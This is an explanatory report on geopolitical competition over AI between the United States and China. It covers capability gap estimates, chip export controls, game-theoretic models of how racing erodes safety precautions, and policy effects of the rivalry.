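# Geopolitical competition over AI, and whether authoritarian states would develop frontier models with less accountability

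## Who is competing, and over what

Geopolitical competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is the rivalry among states to build the most capable AI systems, use them and sell them abroad. The United States and China dominate it. China is a one-party state, and some argue that democracies must stay ahead because a developer under authoritarian rule would face less scrutiny and could misuse powerful AI more easily. The American developer Anthropic made a version of this argument in May 2026. Judging it requires knowing what the two countries are building, how far apart they are, and what counts as being "ahead".

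### Models, chips and weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or close to the highest capability of its time. Most are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then write software, answer questions or carry out long tasks on a computer. The standard rises as models improve, so a frontier model of 2024 is ordinary today.

Building a frontier model takes enormous computing power, or compute. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters (the numbers, often more than a trillion of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output) to improve its predictions. Developers have found that performance rises predictably as they add parameters, data and compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises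 Congress, compares leading models of 2025. Training xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirtieth as many. Running a finished model also uses compute, especially for AI agents, which run a model many times to finish a job. But Luong also reports that returns from scale are diminishing and that better designs improved models in 2025 without enlarging them.

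This compute comes from specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs the best of them, so Washington can influence who gets them. The United States has used export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or models abroad, to restrict China's supply. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a June podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, the China technology researcher Kyle Chan judged that the controls slow Chinese developers in the near term. Over a longer period, they push China to build an entire chip industry of its own, which Chan thinks no single country has ever done. Beijing also limits purchases. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, that Chinese companies needed their government's approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chip even after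 Washington had allowed its sale.

Developers also differ in what they release. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer publishes, so that anyone can run or alter it. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who spoke on the same Brookings podcast, compared a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. For many open-weight models the recipe is incomplete, because their developers don't publish the training data. Publication is also hard to undo. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) noted in an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust those are.

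Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a weaker developer gain some of a stronger model's abilities at low cost. The practice has become a source of friction. In July, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported accusations of intellectual property theft, and in November *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) listed a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. Graylin replies that most developers everywhere distil, and that a country whose researchers publish over 40% of the world's AI papers hardly depends on copying. That publication share shows China has its own talent, but it doesn't establish how any particular model was developed.

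### Who is near the frontier

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead at the end of 2026. The Chinese companies behind them form a larger and less stable group, which Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes as "a rotating cast of dozens". DeepSeek startled investors in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones on a far smaller budget. The e-commerce company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, runs the closed chatbot Doubao, which has more than 100 million daily users.

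Most of these are private firms that operate under state rules and depend on investors' money. Z.ai trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October with backing from the technology company Tencent (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, put the combined annual revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion in August, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic.

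Analysts disagree about how far the state directs Chinese AI companies. Graylin describes firms that fight one another for survival, and says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before January 2025. Yet the state sets rules on what chatbots may say, and Graylin accepts that it can steer companies when it sees a critical interest, as when it pressed leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal makes the stronger claim that the Communist Party is in command, though company and state interests sometimes diverge. The two accounts are compatible if the Party leaves most commercial decisions to the companies but can override any decision it chooses.

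In this debate, an authoritarian state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free elections, and whose courts and press are not independent enough to restrain those rulers. States can be authoritarian to different degrees. Russia holds elections that its leaders do not risk losing, China permits no opposition party, and an elected government can weaken its own courts and press.

China is the only authoritarian state near the frontier. Russia and North Korea are not close, and neither are the Gulf monarchies, despite their spending on data centres. Segal calls the AI world bipolar and estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. Segal places the Gulf states, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea among the "middle powers" that hope for an advantage in some part of the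 supply chain, such as energy or data centres.

### How far behind China is

In June, Edelman said the American lead was three months, six months or 18 months, depending on whom you ask. Published estimates vary almost as much. The most systematic come from organizations that test the models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, into one index. CAISI (2026) ran its own set of benchmarks for its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, and UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has compared models on hacking tasks. Other estimates come from market analysts, whose figures appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026); from politicians, including the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) in a letter to the Commerce Department; and from Chinese state media, including China Daily's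 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

| Source | Date | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best US and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | Frontier models | 2 to 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | 8 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's reported results | 2 months |
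| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall capability | 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Best open-weight model, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews.com | July 2026 | Performance scores | 6%, down from 9% a month earlier |
| Khanna | August 2026 | Leading models | 3 to 6 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Top models' performance | About 3% |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |

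The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of tests matters. CAISI assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fits this formula to all the results to give each model one score, and measures the lag as the time since an American model first reached the same score. DeepSeek's model scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It nearly matched the newest American model, GPT-5.5, on public tests of mathematics and science, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished software test. Developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not, which is a reason to trust the longer estimate. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing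 the results.

The gap also varies by skill. When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) placed it in the top tier, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. The model came first in a public ranking for building web pages. A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the best American models on cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 software-exploitation tasks, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain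 the unevenness.

These comparisons all use publicly available models, which favours China. *GLM-5.3*, an August article in the Interconnects newsletter, estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic hold theirs for months and very probably have far better ones internally. The measured gap also depends on timing, because a new Chinese model narrows it and the next American one widens it again. For this reason, scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports the gap at a given moment separately from the long-run trend.

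Percentage gaps in scores do not directly measure time, since a 6% difference could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year. The gap between open and closed models is also distinct from the gap between China and the United States, although the two have been similar. Counterpoint Research found in July that the only open-weight models in the frontier class were Chinese.

China was four to eight months behind in mid-2026 on the tests that are hardest to tune models for, and Ahmed's November figure does not suggest that the gap has closed since. None of the estimates puts China ahead overall.

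### What the competition is over

The lag in months measures only the race to build the most capable model, which is the prize American developers want most. Chan describes a near-obsessive focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any cognitive task a human can. Many in Washington believe that whoever builds AGI first will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Graylin doubts this, because rivals copy software quickly and the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. One weakness of the nuclear analogy is that a bomb does not help design the next one, while advanced models might speed up AI research. Segal warns that if they do, the leaders could pull further ahead.

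China's government has emphasized domestic adoption more. Its "AI+" initiative of August 2025 set targets for using AI in industry, science and public services, and Luong notes that the Chinese term usually translated as "AGI" refers to broadly capable systems, not necessarily ones that match the human mind. Luong argues that this emphasis could create a useful feedback loop, in which cheap open models spread through factories, the factories produce data that nobody could collect from the internet, and the data improve the next models. Results so far are mixed. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in late 2025, against 28.3% in the United States, though it had less data for China.

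China is still competing at the frontier. Luong calls it an open question whether Beijing prefers its strategy or is making the best of having too few chips, and events since then suggest the second. Huxiu reports that Kimi K3 has about three trillion parameters, that ByteDance is aiming for five to ten trillion, and that DeepSeek and Z.ai are building gigawatt-scale data centres.

A third area of competition is sales abroad, where the leader depends on the measure. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in August 2025. That same month, American models drew 93% of visits to chatbot websites worldwide, according to a RAND study that Luong cites. Lower prices help the Chinese companies. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), while an OpenAI model with the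 same score on a composite index cost $4.81.

China's policy of military-civil fusion speeds the flow of technologies such as AI from companies to the armed forces. The American military, by contrast, can take more than a year to certify a model for classified work, and Graylin cites reports that it used a 20-month-old model to plan recent operations against Iran. If those reports are right, a lead of a few months at the frontier may matter less in war than how quickly a military approves new models.

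### Whether it is a race

American officials often call this competition a race that the country must not lose. Both guests on the Brookings podcast rejected the word. Chan thinks it oversimplifies a contest with several dimensions, in which the United States is stronger in software and China in robots and other physical uses of AI. Edelman said that in the United States, "race" serves largely to justify policies after the fact. The host, Ryan Hass, noted that the Trump administration uses it to defend more energy production and less regulation of AI companies. Edelman thinks the idea of a race has deeper roots in political and economic life in China than in the United States.

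Luong's paper for the Commission does not make the same objection, though it is sometimes read that way. It describes a "contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades, and warns that the United States may lose the race for users worldwide while keeping a narrow lead in capability. It disputes the idea that one breakthrough model decides the outcome. Graylin goes further and denies that there is any finish line.

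Chan rejects the word but still wants the United States to keep a lead in some narrow areas, above all hacking. Chan gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model from April 2026 with an unusual ability to find flaws in software. If China had built such a model first and tried it on American defences, Chan says, that "would be a bad situation for the United States, for sure."

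## Why a race can make every competitor less careful

Rivalry can change how careful a developer is, whether or not "race" is the right word for it. Thorough testing takes time, so a developer that expects a rival to overtake it in the meantime may test less, and the rival may reason the same way. Researchers have modeled this argument mathematically. The models can't predict what a government will do, but they show when it is rational to be careless and when it is rational to hold back.

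These papers all use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They identify equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no competitor would gain by changing only its own, even though the result can be bad for all of them.

### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

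A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, which is its chance of winning without a disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

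s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses this level of care, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Taking more care would give the runner-up a reason to overtake, while taking less would add danger without improving the leader's chance of winning.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead, safety falls to 0.2 if enmity is 1. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety and still win, because the runner-up would rather lose to a safe system than win with a dangerous one.

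The formula uses the runner-up's enmity, so even a leader with no hostility would cut its precautions to stay ahead of a hostile rival. The size of the lead matters just as much, because safety falls towards zero as the lead shrinks to zero, however mild the enmity. This is one reason to worry about a close contest between the United States and China. But nobody knows how to convert a lead of several months into the model's units, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

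The formula also shows why widening a lead doesn't always make the leader safer. If a policy increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises the runner-up's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.40 to 0.375.

Enmity depends partly on what the loser keeps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a rule that the winner must give part of its prize to causes that all the competitors value to some degree. Losing is then less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If the winner gives away half, and competitors find such a donation 20% as bad as a disaster, enmity of 0.5 works like enmity of 0.28. The leader's safety in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a winner with enough power could refuse to comply. The paper is about firms, which are subject to courts, whereas states would need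 a treaty.

### What one careless competitor does to the others

In the basic model, every team takes the risk of disaster equally seriously. The following variation is this author's own illustration and doesn't appear in the published model. Suppose the runner-up counts only a share k of the risk, so that it treats a disaster probability of 1 − s as k(1 − s), whichever team builds the system. Overtaking now seems to be worth 1 − k(1 − s + Δ), and staying behind seems to be worth (1 − e)(1 − k(1 − s)). Setting these equal gives the leader's safety:

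s = 1 − 1/k + Δ/e.

If k = 1, this is the original formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a runner-up that counts only 90% of the risk lowers the leader's safety from 0.40 to about 0.29. The leader sees the same danger as before but takes less care because its rival is more willing to take risks.

The leader never needs to lower its safety level below the size of its lead, because a runner-up that has given up all its precautions cannot gain any more speed by cutting safety. In the example, the leader reaches this minimum of 0.2 when k falls to about 0.83.

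A competitor might have a low k because its officials would escape punishment for a disaster, or because they think a disaster is unlikely. The common fear about authoritarian developers amounts to a claim that their k is low. The algebra neither supports nor refutes that claim, and the formula applies equally if the careless runner-up is a democracy.

### Whether competitors should know where they stand

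Armstrong and colleagues compared the case of full knowledge with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows any capability, including its own. This last case is plausible because an organisation can know exactly what money and staff it has without knowing how hard the problem is.

The table gives the average chance of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated with the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability largely decides the race, and cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning.

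| Conditions | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a shortcut would win the race, while a team that sees a rival just behind it can. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". Once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' as well can raise or lower the risk, because weak teams take risks when they know only their own capability, and evenly matched teams take risks when they know everyone's.

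Adding competitors usually increases the risk. With five teams instead of two in the top row, the risk under complete ignorance rises from zero to 60%. A country with dozens of AI developers could therefore face a dangerous race at home even without a foreign rival.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck, so that a higher score only improves a state's odds. This change overturns part of the earlier result. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close. Overall, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous only if a small lead almost settles it. Otherwise, the race is safer than if each state knew only its own.

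The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can do harm. The American government didn't know how far Germany had got. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. The team showed that this was improbable, but Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about Germany helps explain why the project put speed ahead of caution. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

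Whether openness would make an AI race safer therefore depends partly on the technology. Knowing that a rival is close is dangerous if the first state to reach some threshold gains everything. The case for openness is stronger if small leads come and go, as they have between American and Chinese models.

A laggard's hostility also affects what it does with a dangerous technology. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) predicts that a weak or moderately hostile laggard won't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile laggard that is close behind may gamble by using it early.

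### When developers copy what works

Competitors don't always calculate their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour spreads because others imitate it. In its simulations, 100 developers race in pairs over many rounds. Each round brings a small benefit, and finishing first brings a large prize. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others start out careful and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

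Precautions take money and time. A reckless developer works v times as fast as a careful one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses all its earnings. It could also be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

How long the race lasts turns out to be crucial. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the benefits along the way. Two careful developers share the prize equally. Two reckless ones also share it, but they get there v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. As a group, developers do better with precautions only if (1 − p)v is less than 1, or

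p > 1 − 1/v.

That isn't enough to make caution spread, because a reckless developer usually beats a careful one and takes the whole prize. Suppose half the population is careful, and measure earnings against what a careful developer would make by winning alone. Careful developers then average about 1/4, since they get half the prize against each other and almost nothing against the reckless. Reckless developers average 3(1 − p)v/4. Caution spreads only if

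p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, fear of a setback is enough to keep developers careful. Between the thresholds, developers become reckless even though all of them would be better off if all were careful, so regulation can help. Below 33%, even the group benefits from recklessness, and Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules would do harm.

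For that last conclusion, Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average earnings of the developers in the race. They found the same pattern in versions where a setback hurts other participants, but they don't count people outside the race, so a gamble that suits all the developers could still be bad for everyone else.

In a long race, steady earnings matter more than the distant prize, and careful developers do better. Under some conditions they are more careful than is good for the group. A widespread belief that AGI is close could therefore encourage recklessness even if it is false. The model fits an industry of many firms, which can see and copy one another's success, better than it fits two governments that may compete only once.

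### Whether the size of the disaster deters anyone

It seems natural that states would hold back if a disaster could be bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first drafted in December 2025, argues that they might not. Two states are deciding when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system works and is worth V to the state that deployed it. Otherwise it causes a ruin that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

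- for the state that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other state, −(1 − π)D

The ruin term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state prefers to go first whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if πV exceeds I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where a rational state deploys a system that it expects to leave it worse off than if nobody had deployed one.

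Suppose the system has an even chance of working, deployment means a loss of 1 unit, and ruin means a loss of 100. A state will then rush to deploy once the system is worth more than 2 units, although deployment is worth the risk only above 102. If ruin means a loss of 200 units, deployment is worth the risk only above 202, but a state will still rush to deploy above 2. A worse disaster therefore doesn't deter any state, and it widens the range of values at which states rush to deploy even though the risk isn't worth it.

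A state has even more reason to go first when it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and shows that it equals D times the difference between the two probabilities of success. In the example, a state that gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival 45% has a premium of 5. This is five times the cost of deployment, so the state would go first even if the system were worth nothing to it.

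If a state correctly believes that its rival is less responsible and about to deploy, going first reduces the risk. But both states can believe this about each other, in which case at least one must be wrong and both will hurry. The belief that a rival is less responsible can therefore speed up a race on its own, which matters for any argument that democracies must lead because authoritarian developers are less careful.

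Tan's argument that the risk of ruin cancels out assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys at that moment with the same chance of ruin, so waiting saves nobody. During the Cold War, however, a state that held back from a nuclear first strike could expect to survive, so the horror of war was a reason not to strike. Tan also contrasts the paper with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race has begun and mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of winning.

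*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) presents a more hopeful model. Two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant tasks. Each can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause and take no risk. A state that pauses while its rival races can still win, though it is less likely to. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe, so the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when a state compares racing with pausing.

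Their result depends on the size of that cost, C, which they measure in multiples of the value of a safe victory. The table gives the thresholds that follow from their formulas when the winner takes everything and the more capable state is likely to win.

| Value of C | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning if both choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
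| 3 | Both race or both pause | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When both outcomes are possible, each state will pause if it expects the other to, so the result depends on trust. Between evenly matched states, this is the case when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above that range, each would pause whatever the other did. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A large lead gives the frontrunner room to pause, but when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard uses the pause to catch up.

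Roussel and colleagues show that a pause can serve a state's own interest, but not that it does so now. Whether it does depends on how much harm governments expect. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, polls and new safety institutes to argue that this expectation is rising. Their definition of a pause is odd, because even if both states pause, one of them goes on to build superintelligence safely and gets the benefits of winning. This resembles a slow, careful race more than a ban, and a government might value a real ban quite differently.

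In both of these models, each state makes a single choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other, while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

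Competitors become less careful partly because slowing down means giving up profit growth. Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 20% a year when both advance at full speed, and safety research moves at half that speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would lower their growth by 10 percentage points a year. The firms gain from slowing down together only if racing brings a disaster risk equivalent to more than 10% a year. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the firms give up less growth.

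Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with the "curse of too much information", which concerns a single contest where a team that knows its rival is close can tell when to gamble. When competition continues, firms that can see what their rivals do can also make their own restraint conditional on their rivals' restraint. Tan expects monitoring to have both effects, calming the early stages and provoking a sprint once a rival is close to deployment.

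These papers differ less in their arithmetic than in what they assume happens when one side waits. A larger potential disaster favours restraint if the other side might wait too, but it is no deterrent if the other side is certain to go ahead. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-maximising firms, though they think their results might apply to the United States and China.

### What people did in simulated races

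Researchers can also study a race by having people act it out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among different technologies, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and dice usually determine whether the most advanced systems are safe.

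Races developed in most games. Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it in their own research. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together in a few games, but usually at least one of them broke the agreement. In quite a few other games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Some teams paused development at an earlier stage, and those games often went better. But no team delayed deploying the most advanced system because of an immediate safety concern, though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

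Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as diligent about safety as the American one, which many in the West wouldn't expect. They also portrayed it as more consistent, partly because elections often upset American strategy. They portrayed companies as less responsible than either government. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did, and the Chinese government found it easier to take over a company and make it cooperate. The three facilitators, who describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

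This is evidence of what the players imagined China would do. Of the games held in person, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. The facilitators observed that many players, most of them European or American, were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. A player who believes a one-party state plans calmly for the long term will play it that way, and the game provides no way to test that belief.

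The findings on racing are also weak, for reasons that Gruetzemacher and colleagues largely acknowledge. The facilitators helped design the game, ruled on what players' actions achieved and wrote the paper. They relied heavily on memory, since they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. One purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and many players worked in AI or were training to do so. Teams that chose to deploy put no real population or career at risk. The sessions are more useful for suggesting possibilities that the formal models miss, such as an attack by the losing side, than for showing how likely those are.

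### What the models leave out

In the models of Armstrong, Tan and Roussel, the race has one finish line and one winner. Roussel and colleagues note that the loser might still build its own system, which would bring a second risk of disaster. Rivals can also copy a leader's methods or download an open-weight model. Competitors have less reason to take risks to win when winning is less decisive.

These models also assume that safety work slows a developer down. Sometimes it does, as when a company delays a release to run more tests. But work that makes a system more reliable can also make it more useful, so a model that treats every precaution as a handicap will exaggerate the temptation to cut corners.

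Enmity is fixed in the basic model, but in practice it depends partly on what a state expects its rival to do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines that expectation. One state may gain a decisive advantage, and only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. It can signal its intentions beforehand. A believable signal of restraint would make losing less frightening, and so have the same effect as lower enmity.

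A race can also change conditions that are fixed in the models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing leaves less time to work out how to control advanced AI, makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and encourages secrecy. In most of the models, by contrast, the amount of information is set in advance, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same speed however fiercely the firms compete.

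In these models, a disaster occurs when a system fails or escapes control. If a government wins safely and then uses AI to oppress its own people, the outcome counts as a success in the models of Armstrong and Roussel. The payoffs include the rival's displeasure but not the welfare of the people living under the winner. Much of the fear of authoritarian AI concerns such oppression, so a model of accidents can address only part of that fear.

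Finally, each state or company in the models acts as a single person. Roussel and colleagues point out that real decisions come from contests inside a country, such as a party's effort to win the next election. Officials who would keep their posts after a disaster have less reason to prevent one than officials who would lose them. That difference could determine how much of the risk a developer takes into account, and it depends on who can question and penalize the developer.

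## What rivalry has done to policy and to developers' conduct

In theory, a close rival gives a developer a reason to take fewer precautions. Real cases are harder to interpret, because politicians and executives cite competition to defend things they wanted to do anyway. Since 2022, the US government has cited China as a reason both to leave AI companies alone and to restrain them. American companies have loosened some safety commitments, citing their competitors. China has passed up some chances to move faster.

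### China as a reason to regulate less

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later he signed another that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

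In a May 2025 interview, the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous. He said he didn't know, because China might continue and Americans might end up dependent on Chinese AI. Tan's model rests on the same assumption, that waiting protects nobody if the other side goes ahead.

Companies have also cited competition with China when lobbying. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws and to protect their right to train on copyrighted text. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such text freely and American ones could not.

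In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though the moratorium's backers had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Trump pursued the same goal as the moratorium by executive order that December. The order said that to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

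In talks with China about AI risks at the White House summit in September 2026, Trump agreed to an alert system for AI incidents but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Chip controls

The same rivalry led Washington to intervene more on chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the current controls in October 2022 and broadened them a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary, describes the aim as keeping China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate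 parent in China, even if the chips go to another country.

Biden's last rule, in January 2025, went much further, extending licensing to most of the world and covering the weights of the most advanced closed models as well as chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as a bargain in which foreign buyers who accepted safety and security conditions would get access to the best American models and large clusters of chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

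In September 2025, the bureau issued the "Affiliates Rule", which extended existing restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own. Six weeks later, it suspended the rule for a year, after talks between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* notes that China in turn suspended new limits on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. Manufacturers of weapons and cars need those materials, so Washington had security as well as economic reasons for the exchange. But the exchange also showed that the United States would trade away some of its controls.

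In January 2026, the US government relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications, which the government had previously presumed it would refuse.

Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on exports to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but told legitimate data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the guidance only reminded exporters of an existing duty. The 2023 licence requirement still applied even though the government had stopped enforcing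 Biden's later rule.

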